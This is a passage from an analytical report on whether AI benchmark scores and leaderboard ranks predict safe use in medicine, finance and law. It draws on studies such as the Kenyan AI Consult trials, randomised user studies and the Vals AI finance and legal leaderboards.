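| Bean and colleagues | 445, general | About 238 (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity. About 71 (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Under 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | 56, medical | 30 gave a convincing analysis of whether they covered their subject, and 21 used highly realistic scenarios. 50 did not test whether small changes to a question upset the model, and 51 did not test how it handles uncertainty |
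| Yu and colleagues | 210, safety | 166 relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. 36 distinguished levels of harm, 14 of them with a principled reason. 143 used a single exchange with the model |

The 53.4% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a benchmark's designers could provide "evidence" just by arguing that their tasks resemble what users want. The counts are also less reliable than they look, because pairs of Bean and colleagues' experts agreed only moderately when they read the same paper, and Chen and colleagues had a language model propose scores before three researchers corrected them. Still, the large gaps would remain even with a fair amount of error. A confident wrong answer in medicine can kill, so it is a serious omission that 51 of 56 medical benchmarks had no test of uncertainty.

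A benchmark with no validity study may still predict safety, but nobody has checked. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores often failed to be reliably useful. These cases show that the problem occurs in several fields, but not how common it is, since people may be more likely to write up a surprising failure than a routine success.

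*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre listed nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks, including weak construct validity and gaming. According to Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts, found that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance.

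### A study that could settle predictive validity

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, acknowledges that nobody has shown that the benchmark's scores predict results in deployment. It calls for long-term studies that compare ranks with incident rates and audit findings.

In medicine, such a study might follow 200 hospitals that use diagnostic tools built on models of very different rank. Before it began, the researchers would record each tool's score, version and settings, and publish their analysis plan. Otherwise they could search dozens of leaderboards afterwards for one that happened to match the safety results. They would also log every update, so that they didn't pair one version's safety record with another's score.

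They would then need incident rates, which means counting uses as well as harms. Ten incidents in 1,000 uses is a much higher rate than 20 in 100,000. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with estimates for American teenagers who discuss suicide attempts with chatbots. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a good standard in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A simple count of incidents would make the more popular product look much more dangerous.

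Voluntary reports are not enough either. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators advise companies not to use spontaneous reports to calculate how common a side effect is. A hospital that encourages staff to report mistakes would look worse than one that hides them. It would be better for clinicians to review a random sample of cases at every hospital, without knowing the tool's rank.

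Differences between hospitals could mislead the researchers in either direction. Rich hospitals may buy the top-ranked tools and employ more people to catch errors, which would make rank look more useful than it is. Specialist hospitals may buy the same tools but treat sicker patients, which would make rank look less useful. The researchers could adjust for staffing, training, patients' illnesses and how doctors use the tool. A stronger design would have each hospital use two tools in random order, so that the same staff use both on similar patients.

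The researchers would also have to check whether a sector score, such as a medical one, still predicts harm once they account for a model's age and general ability. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' general ability. If newer tools are safer because their vendors have fixed old faults, any benchmark on which newer models do better will appear to predict safety.

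Even a well-run study could find a much weaker correlation between scores and incident rates than the real one, because both measures are noisy. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the incident rates). If the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.7 × √0.4, or about 0.44. Incident rates are likely to be noisier than scores. A hospital that averages two serious incidents a year could, by chance, have none or five in a given year.

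A narrow range of scores shrinks the correlation further. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. If the researchers studied only the top-ranked tools, and their scores varied a quarter as much as those of the whole field, the standard formula would cut the correlation from 0.44 to about 0.12. They would need about 40 independent systems to detect a correlation of 0.44 reliably, but more than 500 to detect one of 0.12. The study should therefore include middling and low-ranked tools that hospitals already use.

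A contest for AI agents shows how hard such results are to interpret. Patel and colleagues compared teams' ranks on a public leaderboard with their ranks on a hidden test. The correlation was 0.69 for 20 teams on planning tasks, even though those teams shared only eight distinct public scores. For 13 teams on execution tasks, it was −0.13, with a plausible range from −0.64 to 0.45, so the leaderboard for those tasks could be moderately useful or thoroughly misleading. Neither correlation measures harm in use, because the hidden evaluation was also a test.

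A hospital choosing a tool sees only the noisy score and is usually comparing products near the top. It can't correct for noise and a narrow range of scores, as researchers can when they estimate how closely the underlying skill is related to safety. In the example, the correlation that matters for the hospital's decision is 0.12, even though the true correlation across the whole field is 0.7.

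## Whether scores predict safe use in medicine

HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and MedHELM measure how well a model answers medical questions or handles clinical paperwork, but none tracks what happens to patients afterwards. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI chose the benchmark's 525 tasks from a pool of 15,079 conversations. *MDIA* reports a high score for the system but describes such benchmarks as technical proxies that can't replace clinical trials or studies of patients' outcomes.

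### Where the leading models stood in late 2026

*InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison from November, tested 22 models on five medical benchmarks and averaged the results. The benchmarks cover doctors' questions (HealthBench Professional), difficult diagnoses, work inside a simulated patient record, medical computing, and healthcare administration. The comparison left out the original HealthBench because it didn't separate current models well enough. MedHELM's 2025 results can't substitute for it because they cover none of the 22 models.

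| Model | Overall | Reasoning | Administration | Safety and ethics tasks in HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 22.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 25.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 58.7 | 16.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 58.3 | 14.2 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.7 | 45.4 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
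| Grok 4.7 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 24.9 | 49.1 |

The table lists the top seven models by overall score, out of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks just above Grok 4.7 but scored less than half as much on the safety and ethics tasks. A hospital that used overall rank as a guide to safety would choose the less safe of the two, at least by this measure. OpenAI's two models came fourth and fifth overall, yet on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI built, one or the other ranked first among the ten best models in each of the six kinds of medical expertise.

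The simulated patient record benchmark has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total. A model completes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it, so small error rates add up. The ten best models together failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, a pass rate of about 86%. If failures were independent, a model with that pass rate would complete about 38% of cases with the average number of checkpoints. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 86% to a ward where the model would complete closer to 38% of tasks without a mistake.

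### When researchers change the test

A model that reasons about the patient in an exam question should still answer correctly when the question changes slightly. Suhana Bedi and colleagues tested this in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025. They replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models scored lower on the changed questions, with drops from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

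People also tend to find "none of the above" questions harder, so part of the fall in scores may come from the format. But it is still worrying that a model can lose a third of its marks when a familiar answer is removed, because patients often have something other than the textbook condition their symptoms suggest.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers gave six leading models, including GPT-5, questions from six benchmarks that combine text with medical images. The models changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, and they often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image. A question about a chest X-ray might mention that the patient smokes heavily and is losing weight, which is enough to guess cancer. A hospital buying a tool to read X-rays learns little from a score that the tool could have earned from the text alone.

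Models also score lower when a test moves from medical knowledge towards individual patients. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on material in Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.975 to 0.997 for knowledge of medical guidelines, but 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios from real laboratory work. In those scenarios they were fairly good at finding the relevant facts about a patient (0.770 on average), but poor at matching those facts to evidence (0.165) and recommending what to do (0.160). The models' ranking also varied between levels of the benchmark, so a model's rank on guideline knowledge was not a reliable guide to how well it applied the guidelines.

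Leaked questions can't explain all the high exam scores, but models do look worse on fresh questions. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *LiveClin* with 239 physicians, who helped turn recent case reports into 6,605 questions. The team plans to renew the questions twice a year. The best of 26 models reached 35.7% accuracy on whole cases. Those models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

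These studies show that a high exam score can overstate medical skill. They couldn't measure how much harm this causes, because no patient or doctor acted on the answers.

### When people use the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study, compared benchmark scores with the decisions people made after consulting a model. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten invented medical cases, such as a student who develops a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

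The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. Each group produced 600 responses. When given the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

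The transcripts show where communication between people and the models failed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but usually among other suggestions, and people were bad at picking the right one. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

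Bean and colleagues then scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the cases. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a case while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. The team also replaced the people with chatbots that played patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results at best weakly predicted which cases real people would find hard.

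This is direct evidence against using an exam score to predict safe use by the public, though it covers only three models from 2024 and people asked to imagine they were ill. Three models are too few to test whether rank matters. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions without a user involved, and Command R+ was the worst. In conversations with users, however, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, though the margin could be due to chance.

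A better benchmark could close about half of the gap. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, divided the fall in the share of cases with a relevant condition into steps:

- with full cases written by doctors, the models scored 95%;
- with a single message in a patient's own words, 83%;
- with a conversation of several messages, 64%;
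- after people had decided what to believe, 34%.

Test designers can reproduce the fall from 95% to 64% by using patients' messages and longer conversations. The further 30-point fall depends on what people do with the advice, so measuring it requires real people. These figures come from one study, and how much of the first fall is attributed to each change depends on the order in which the researchers made them.

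### Newer models and the same problem

Stronger models may have narrowed this gap since 2024, because a good model could ask for the missing details and give one clear recommendation. There is less evidence on newer models, and most of it comes from tests without users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time about whether a patient needed emergency care, ordinary care or none. The study found no overall improvement with newer models, although they were passing increasingly hard exams. It included o4-mini but predates the GPT-6 models.

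A November 2026 comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, judged urgency best and was the most consistent. But all three models, including GPT-5.5, sometimes underestimated the urgency of a case and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases, so ranking first did not show that a model was safe for patients to use.

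Google has tested newer systems with real users. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 American adults to prepare for a doctor's appointment with either an ordinary chatbot or one of two agents that led them through set steps. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about as safe as the chatbot's. Users of the agents also felt prepared more often. Feeling prepared doesn't guarantee the right treatment, but the study suggests that careful design can recover some of what people lose in conversation.

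Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a smaller study at one hospital. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group, and by the 3/n rule the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and works without a doctor in the room. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during a visit and comments on them. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in a baby's heart that she says she would normally have missed. She credits the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

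The first version of Penda's tool gave advice only when an officer asked for it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of its answers from July to September 2024. Ninety-nine per cent followed local guidelines, but 7.8% contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable drug. Officers adopted 67 of these 115 recommendations, at least in part. Follow-up found no injured patients. The tool would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark that checked only whether advice followed the guidelines.

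The second version runs in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must open a red alert before they continue, but can then ignore it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used AI, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the underlying GPT-4o model, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

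The benefit depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. Penda's staff then watched clinicians use the tool and found that answers arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the delay to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the alerts, coached clinicians and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved. Over the next seven weeks, treatment errors fell by 12.7%. The ranges around the two figures overlap, so the true improvement between the two periods may be smaller than they suggest. GPT-4o's place on any leaderboard would not have helped predict that improvement.

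Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, because clinicians won't wait for a better answer while a patient is in the room. A hospital that bought a model based on rank alone could end up with a tool its staff ignore.

Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with AI models in place of physicians. Ratings by GPT-4.1, which also grades HealthBench, showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The models agreed with individual physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so the usual check of an AI grader, measuring its agreement with physicians, would not have revealed the difference.

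### From fewer errors to healthier patients

A later trial couldn't confirm the health benefit expected from fewer errors in the notes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

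Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The groups had different mixes of clinics, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers who used it. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of 1,000 red alerts, although the reviewers considered 92% of that advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate.

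The trial measured patients' health and had an independent panel judge the outcomes, so it is better evidence of whether the tool helps patients than Korom and colleagues' study. But it was too small to detect modest benefits or rare harms. The researchers calculated that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Raman and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2026 study led by Jason Abaluck. Health workers who used a language model reconsidered their diagnoses and liked the notes it helped them write, but they did not get better at giving tests, such as malaria tests, to the patients who needed them. In both studies, a benchmark that scored the notes would have shown success.

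Nobody can use the Kenyan results to check a ranking, because every clinician with AI had the same model. Some of the same researchers have built a benchmark from local cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 of those cases. It did not include GPT-4o, the model used in the clinics, so no model has both a score on this benchmark and outcomes from those clinics.

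Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. The clinics therefore had no official approval to rely on, and they ran trials. Many decision-support tools in the United States also lack official approval.

### Authorised devices and the Epic sepsis model

A regulator's permission doesn't guarantee that anybody has tested a product on patients. In a study published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

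Recalls are a rough measure of harm because they depend on how many devices a company sells and how closely it monitors them. Companies also often fix a fault before it injures anyone. Even so, the study suggests that testing a device in clinical use before sale catches some faults that would otherwise appear after sale.

The best-known failure of a hospital prediction tool involved an accuracy figure reported by its vendor, not a public leaderboard score. Epic, a large American health records company, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, University of Michigan researchers published a test on 27,697 of their own hospital's patients and found an accuracy of 0.63. The model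 missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, about eight alerts for every case it caught.

Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In April 2024 the FDA authorised another company's AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The 2021 result concerns an older kind of model, so it can't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The lesson about local testing still holds, because sepsis alarms depend on how each hospital records patient data and when its doctors order tests.

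The main studies differ in how close they come to patients, and few of them test whether a benchmark's scores or ranks are useful.

| Study | What it measured | Does it test score or rank? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedi's altered exam questions | Exam answers | Score, against a changed version of the same test |
| *The Illusion of Readiness* | Answers with images removed or prompts changed | Score, against changed versions of the same tests |
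| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Answers about guidelines and written cases | Both, but only against other parts of the test |
| Bean and colleagues | Decisions by people imagining an illness | Score |
| *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* | Clinicians' ratings and how prepared patients felt | Neither |
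| Korom and colleagues | Errors in real visits | Neither |
| Agweyu and colleagues' trial | Treatment failure within 14 days | Neither |
| Dai's study of recalls | Recalls of authorised devices | Neither |
| Michigan's test of the Epic model | Sepsis cases found at one hospital | Score, but the vendor's own figure |

### The case that tests and clinics improve together

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly object that the most damaging results come from old models. Bean and colleagues' participants used models from 2024, and Penda's clinicians used GPT-4o, which today's leading models far surpass. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and more safely, and describe their trial as a snapshot.

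There is also evidence that rankings carry over from one test to another. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two leaders in MedHELM's 2025 results, lost the fewest marks when Bedi changed the exam questions. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better both on exam questions and in clinicians' ratings of answers to real queries, so the exam ranking held on a task closer to practice. Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.59 between scores on exams and on clinical tasks also supports this.

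Trained users can get much more from a model than the public did in Bean and colleagues' study. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those who used a model gave the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can recognise a good suggestion. Other trials have been less encouraging, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the earlier evidence in realistic settings limited and mixed.

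It is therefore reasonable to expect a much higher-scoring model to give better advice in a clinic, so a hospital still using a 2024 model has good reason to try a new one. Scores are less help in choosing between the first and fourth models on a leaderboard. Models near the top have similar scores, and at Penda better engineering and coaching may have tripled the benefit without a change of model. Clinics also get better at using AI every year while vendors release better models, so scores and clinical results can improve together even if one doesn't cause the other.

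Using patients' outcomes to test whether scores predict safe use would require a very large trial. Agweyu and colleagues needed about 9,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Suppose treatment failed in 1.8% of patients with the first-ranked model and 2.0% with the fourth. By the standard formula, detecting that difference would take about 73,000 patients per group, or about 220,000 in total with the same allowance Agweyu and colleagues made for patients who share a clinician. Treatment errors are much more common, so a study of them could be smaller. Distinguishing an error rate of 50% from one of 48% would take about 20,000 rated visits, before allowing for shared clinicians. Trials of roughly this size are possible. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment on a medical chatbot for patients that covered more than 17,000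 visits in about a month.

Before signing a contract, a hospital can check whether a leaderboard ranking holds for its own patients, using far fewer of them than a trial needs. During its 2025 study, Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians in the comparison group, recording the alerts they would have seen. A hospital could run the first- and fourth-ranked models silently on the same few hundred visits and ask its doctors to judge the cases where the two disagree, without telling them which model gave which advice. It would still need a trial to see how its staff respond to the advice.

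## Whether scores predict safe use in finance and legal work

The Kenyan trials followed patients after an AI tool had advised their clinicians. The main public tests in finance and law measure whether a model read a company's accounts or a contract correctly, but not whether a bank then lost money or a client lost a case.

### What the finance benchmarks ask

Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests models on the kind of questions an investment bank might give a junior analyst. One question is whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer to owing one. The model has to find the company's filings, calculate the share of premiums spent on medical care and compare it with the legal minimum. It has two hours and six tools, including a calculator and a search engine for filings. Vals keeps 450 of the benchmark's 927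 questions secret and bases the leaderboard on those alone.

Three language models mark each answer against a list of weighted checks. An answer that fails even one check labelled a "dealbreaker" scores zero. That suits finance, where one wrong figure can ruin an otherwise careful report. On 29 October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.4%. It scored 84.8% on analysing earnings, but the best score by any language model on building financial models, such as cash-flow forecasts, was 34.5%. Vals also counts the answers that pass every check, and gives two figures for the best result, 50.88% and 55.79%. On either figure, a bank would have to correct nearly half of the top model's answers to questions this hard.

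Two older tests cover loans and tax. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) tests models on credit agreements, which are contracts for bank loans to large companies and often run to more than 200 pages. Some of its 858 test questions require a fact, such as the name of the borrower's lawyers, and others require a judgement, such as whether any terms are unusual for the market. Vals AI's *TaxEval* (2026) has 1,223 test questions. In a published example, the model must work out that a married man with interest from two kinds of bond and a profit on an artwork owes $18,280. Models earn marks for their reasoning as well as their answers.

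Claude Opus 5 led CorpFin with 73.2% on 12 August 2026, and Muse Spark 1.2 led TaxEval with 80.4% on 1 September. Vals has retired both tests as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the leading models well. A bank may still find CorpFin useful, because the best model got more than a quarter of its answers on credit agreements wrong. Gemini 4 Argon, which leads on company filings, appears in neither table, so a bank can't look up how it handles loans or tax.

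The TaxEval scores are also hard to interpret. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 74.5%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.1%. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points on a test of that length. On CorpFin, the same two models are 27 points apart. Perhaps newer models have barely improved at tax, or perhaps many of the lost marks come from ambiguous questions and strict marking. A bank choosing tax software would have to read the failed answers to find out which explanation is right.

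*Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which explains the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's investment, compares the company to Moody's, S&P and UL, which tests the safety of electrical goods. Given the history of credit ratings, that comparison also gives buyers reason to ask who pays Vals. The company sells practice questions that developers can use to improve their models, including 340 on credit agreements. The test questions stay secret, but a developer who pays can train on very similar ones.

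AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide from a vendor, compares five finance tests and concludes that none gives a product score a buyer can rely on. One of them, Deep FinResearch Bench, grades whole research reports, and professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.31 for the AI systems. AllMind hasn't submitted a product to any of these tests, so it has a reason to play them down. Still, its conclusion is plausible for Finance Agent v2, which runs every model with the same standard tools, whereas a bank buys a product whose vendor has chosen the tools, prompts and data.

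### From 452 public tests to 38 parts of a bank

A bank that wants to compare models can find hundreds of public scores, few of them about banking. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, tried to make those scores more useful. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and combined results from 452 tests and 288 models into ratings for 38 areas of a bank's work, such as payments, cards and compliance. The method has four steps:

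1. Assign each test to one or more of 41 work activities on a US government list. A coding test, for example, counts towards "working with computers".
2. Give each test a weight, w = d × c × r. Here d is how widely the test spreads out the top ten recent models, c is the share of recent models with a score on it, and r is how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1.
3. Treat each test as a series of matches between pairs of models. The higher scorer wins and takes rating points from the loser, as in chess, and a test with a larger weight moves more points.
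4. Average a model's ratings across the activities that belong to each area of the bank.

The weights let the ratings keep up with new models. Once all the leading models do equally well on an old test, d falls towards zero and the test stops counting. But the same formula gives little weight to specialist tests. Hudson gives the example of a test that separates the leaders very well (0.9) but that few models have taken (0.2), most of them older (0.3). Its weight is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054. When two equally rated models are compared, the winner gains 16 points on a test with full weight but less than one point on this test. A new test of money-laundering rules could easily have a weight this low, even though a compliance officer might care about it more than about all the others.

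Some of the assignments are also very loose. Trade banking finances imports and exports, while wholesale trading trades in markets, but every model gets the same rating for both because both ratings depend on a single activity, "analyzing data or information". The 87 tests for that activity include school mathematics contests. The rating for "product specific fulfillment", which covers delivering a bank's products, comes entirely from "assisting and caring for others", an activity whose tests include the medical benchmark HealthBench. Seventeen of the 41 activities have no public tests. Most of these are physical or managerial, but they include negotiating and resolving conflicts, which a bank's staff do every day.

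Hudson checked the ratings in four ways. Changing the weights left the order of models much the same, with rank correlations above 0.90. Hudson also removed parts of the formula, compared the ratings for four areas with the overall ranking, and counted how many models had enough scores in each area. Neither Hudson's framework nor Vals's finance tables compares scores with losses, complaints or supervisors' findings, so they offer no direct evidence that a bank would be safer with the top-ranked model than with the tenth.

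Hudson accepts this and calls a rating "a screening tool, not a deployment certification", partly because the data mix independent results with scores that developers reported for their own models, and partly because a model with a good average can still have a serious weakness. It might, for example, handle customers politely but invent facts about their accounts. For contract review, Hudson would shortlist models by their ratings for compliance and document management, then test them on material from the actual task.

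Banks have a good practical reason to screen models by public score. Before a bank can test a model on its own data, it has to review the supplier's security, agree terms and set up access controls. Doing that for every new release would overwhelm most banks, and a public score can help them narrow fifty candidates to five. A bank that then skips its own test is treating the score as quasi-certification.

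### What a bank must do that no score covers

Hudson cites 2026 guidance in which Australia's bank supervisor lists accountability, auditability and human oversight among the things a bank needs. Benchmark scores do not measure any of these three.

High scores also don't show that a model meets local rules. A US lender that turns down a loan application must be able to give the applicant the specific reasons. A model might predict defaults very well but offer a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, and the lender would then break the rule even though the model was accurate. Hudson warns that a model with high scores on compliance tests may still get a local regulatory definition wrong or breach a bank's own policies. A worldwide ranking can't account for every country's definitions or every bank's policies.

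A bank that uses an AI assistant needs an audit trail to handle customer complaints. Suppose the assistant advises the bank not to refund a disputed payment, and the customer challenges the decision six months later. The bank has to find out which version of the model gave the advice, which documents it was given and which employee approved the refusal. A score on Finance Agent v2 doesn't reflect whether the bank can do this, because the records depend on the software around the model and on what the bank chose to keep.

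Putting a person in the process doesn't settle who is responsible either. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board put more emphasis on keeping overall accountability. A clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day can't examine each one closely. The bank has to decide how many one person can check, and neither a vendor's rank nor its claim to have been through the federal cyber test helps it decide.

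### LegalBench and how ranks change between tests

Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) reports scores on an open collection of legal reasoning tasks. Models must spot legal issues, recall rules, explain how rules apply, predict outcomes, interpret legal text and recognise an argument's function. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.30%. The questions are public, so their presence in training data could have raised any of these scores.

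One published example is a question about where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notice that a lawsuit has begun. Vals marks Rule 5 wrong, though it acknowledges that both rules deal with notice. A good junior lawyer would ask which kind of notice was meant, but on this test a model gets credit for guessing what the questioner had in mind.

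The table shows how six models ranked on the three finance tests and LegalBench, with their scores in brackets. Vals updated the four leaderboards on different dates between August and October 2026.

| Model | Finance Agent v2 (81 models) | CorpFin (134 models) | TaxEval (145 models) | LegalBench (151 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 20th (56.3%) | 2nd (71.8%) | 5th (76.9%) | 1st (88.6%) |
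| Claude Opus 5 | 10th (58.6%) | 1st (73.2%) | 23rd (75.1%) | 9th (87.0%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 4th (60.6%) | 5th (70.9%) | 1st (80.4%) | 23rd (85.3%) |
| Kimi K3 | 36th (53.1%) | 3rd (71.6%) | 12th (75.7%) | 16th (86.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32nd (53.8%) | 39th (64.4%) | 30th (74.8%) | 10th (87.0%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21st (56.3%) | 46th (63.3%) | 26th (74.9%) | 12th (86.7%) |

A vendor using Claude Opus 5 could truthfully advertise that the model came first in finance, and a rival could truthfully point out that it came 23rd. But many of the gaps in score are small. Only 3.3 points separate first from 23rd on LegalBench, so a fall of 22 places there doesn't necessarily mean much.

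Specialised training can produce much larger differences. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, judging by its name a finance edition of Ling 3.0 Flash, scored 54.9% on Finance Agent v2 against 30.3% for the ordinary version, but did worse on LegalBench, with 68.7% against 79.7%. Zhu found that one general ability explains most of the variation between models, but this pair shows that a buyer can sometimes learn something from a sector score that isn't visible in a general ranking. The scores don't measure how much of the finance gain would carry over to an analyst's work.

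### The vendors missing from the legal reports

Vals AI has also tested AI products sold to lawyers, which are closer than bare models to what law firms deploy. In February 2025 it compared four of these products on seven tasks, using more than 500 samples of work from law firms. It gave the same tasks to lawyers, who thought the work came from an ordinary client. Harvey Assistant scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents, while the lawyers scored 70.1%. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract), with a score of 79.7%. Harvey scored 65.0%, the higher score of the two tools tested on that task.

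Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) covered legal research, the task in which AI tools are notorious for inventing cases. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists the participants in both reports.

| Report | Products with published scores | Vendors that withdrew or stayed out |
|---|---|---|
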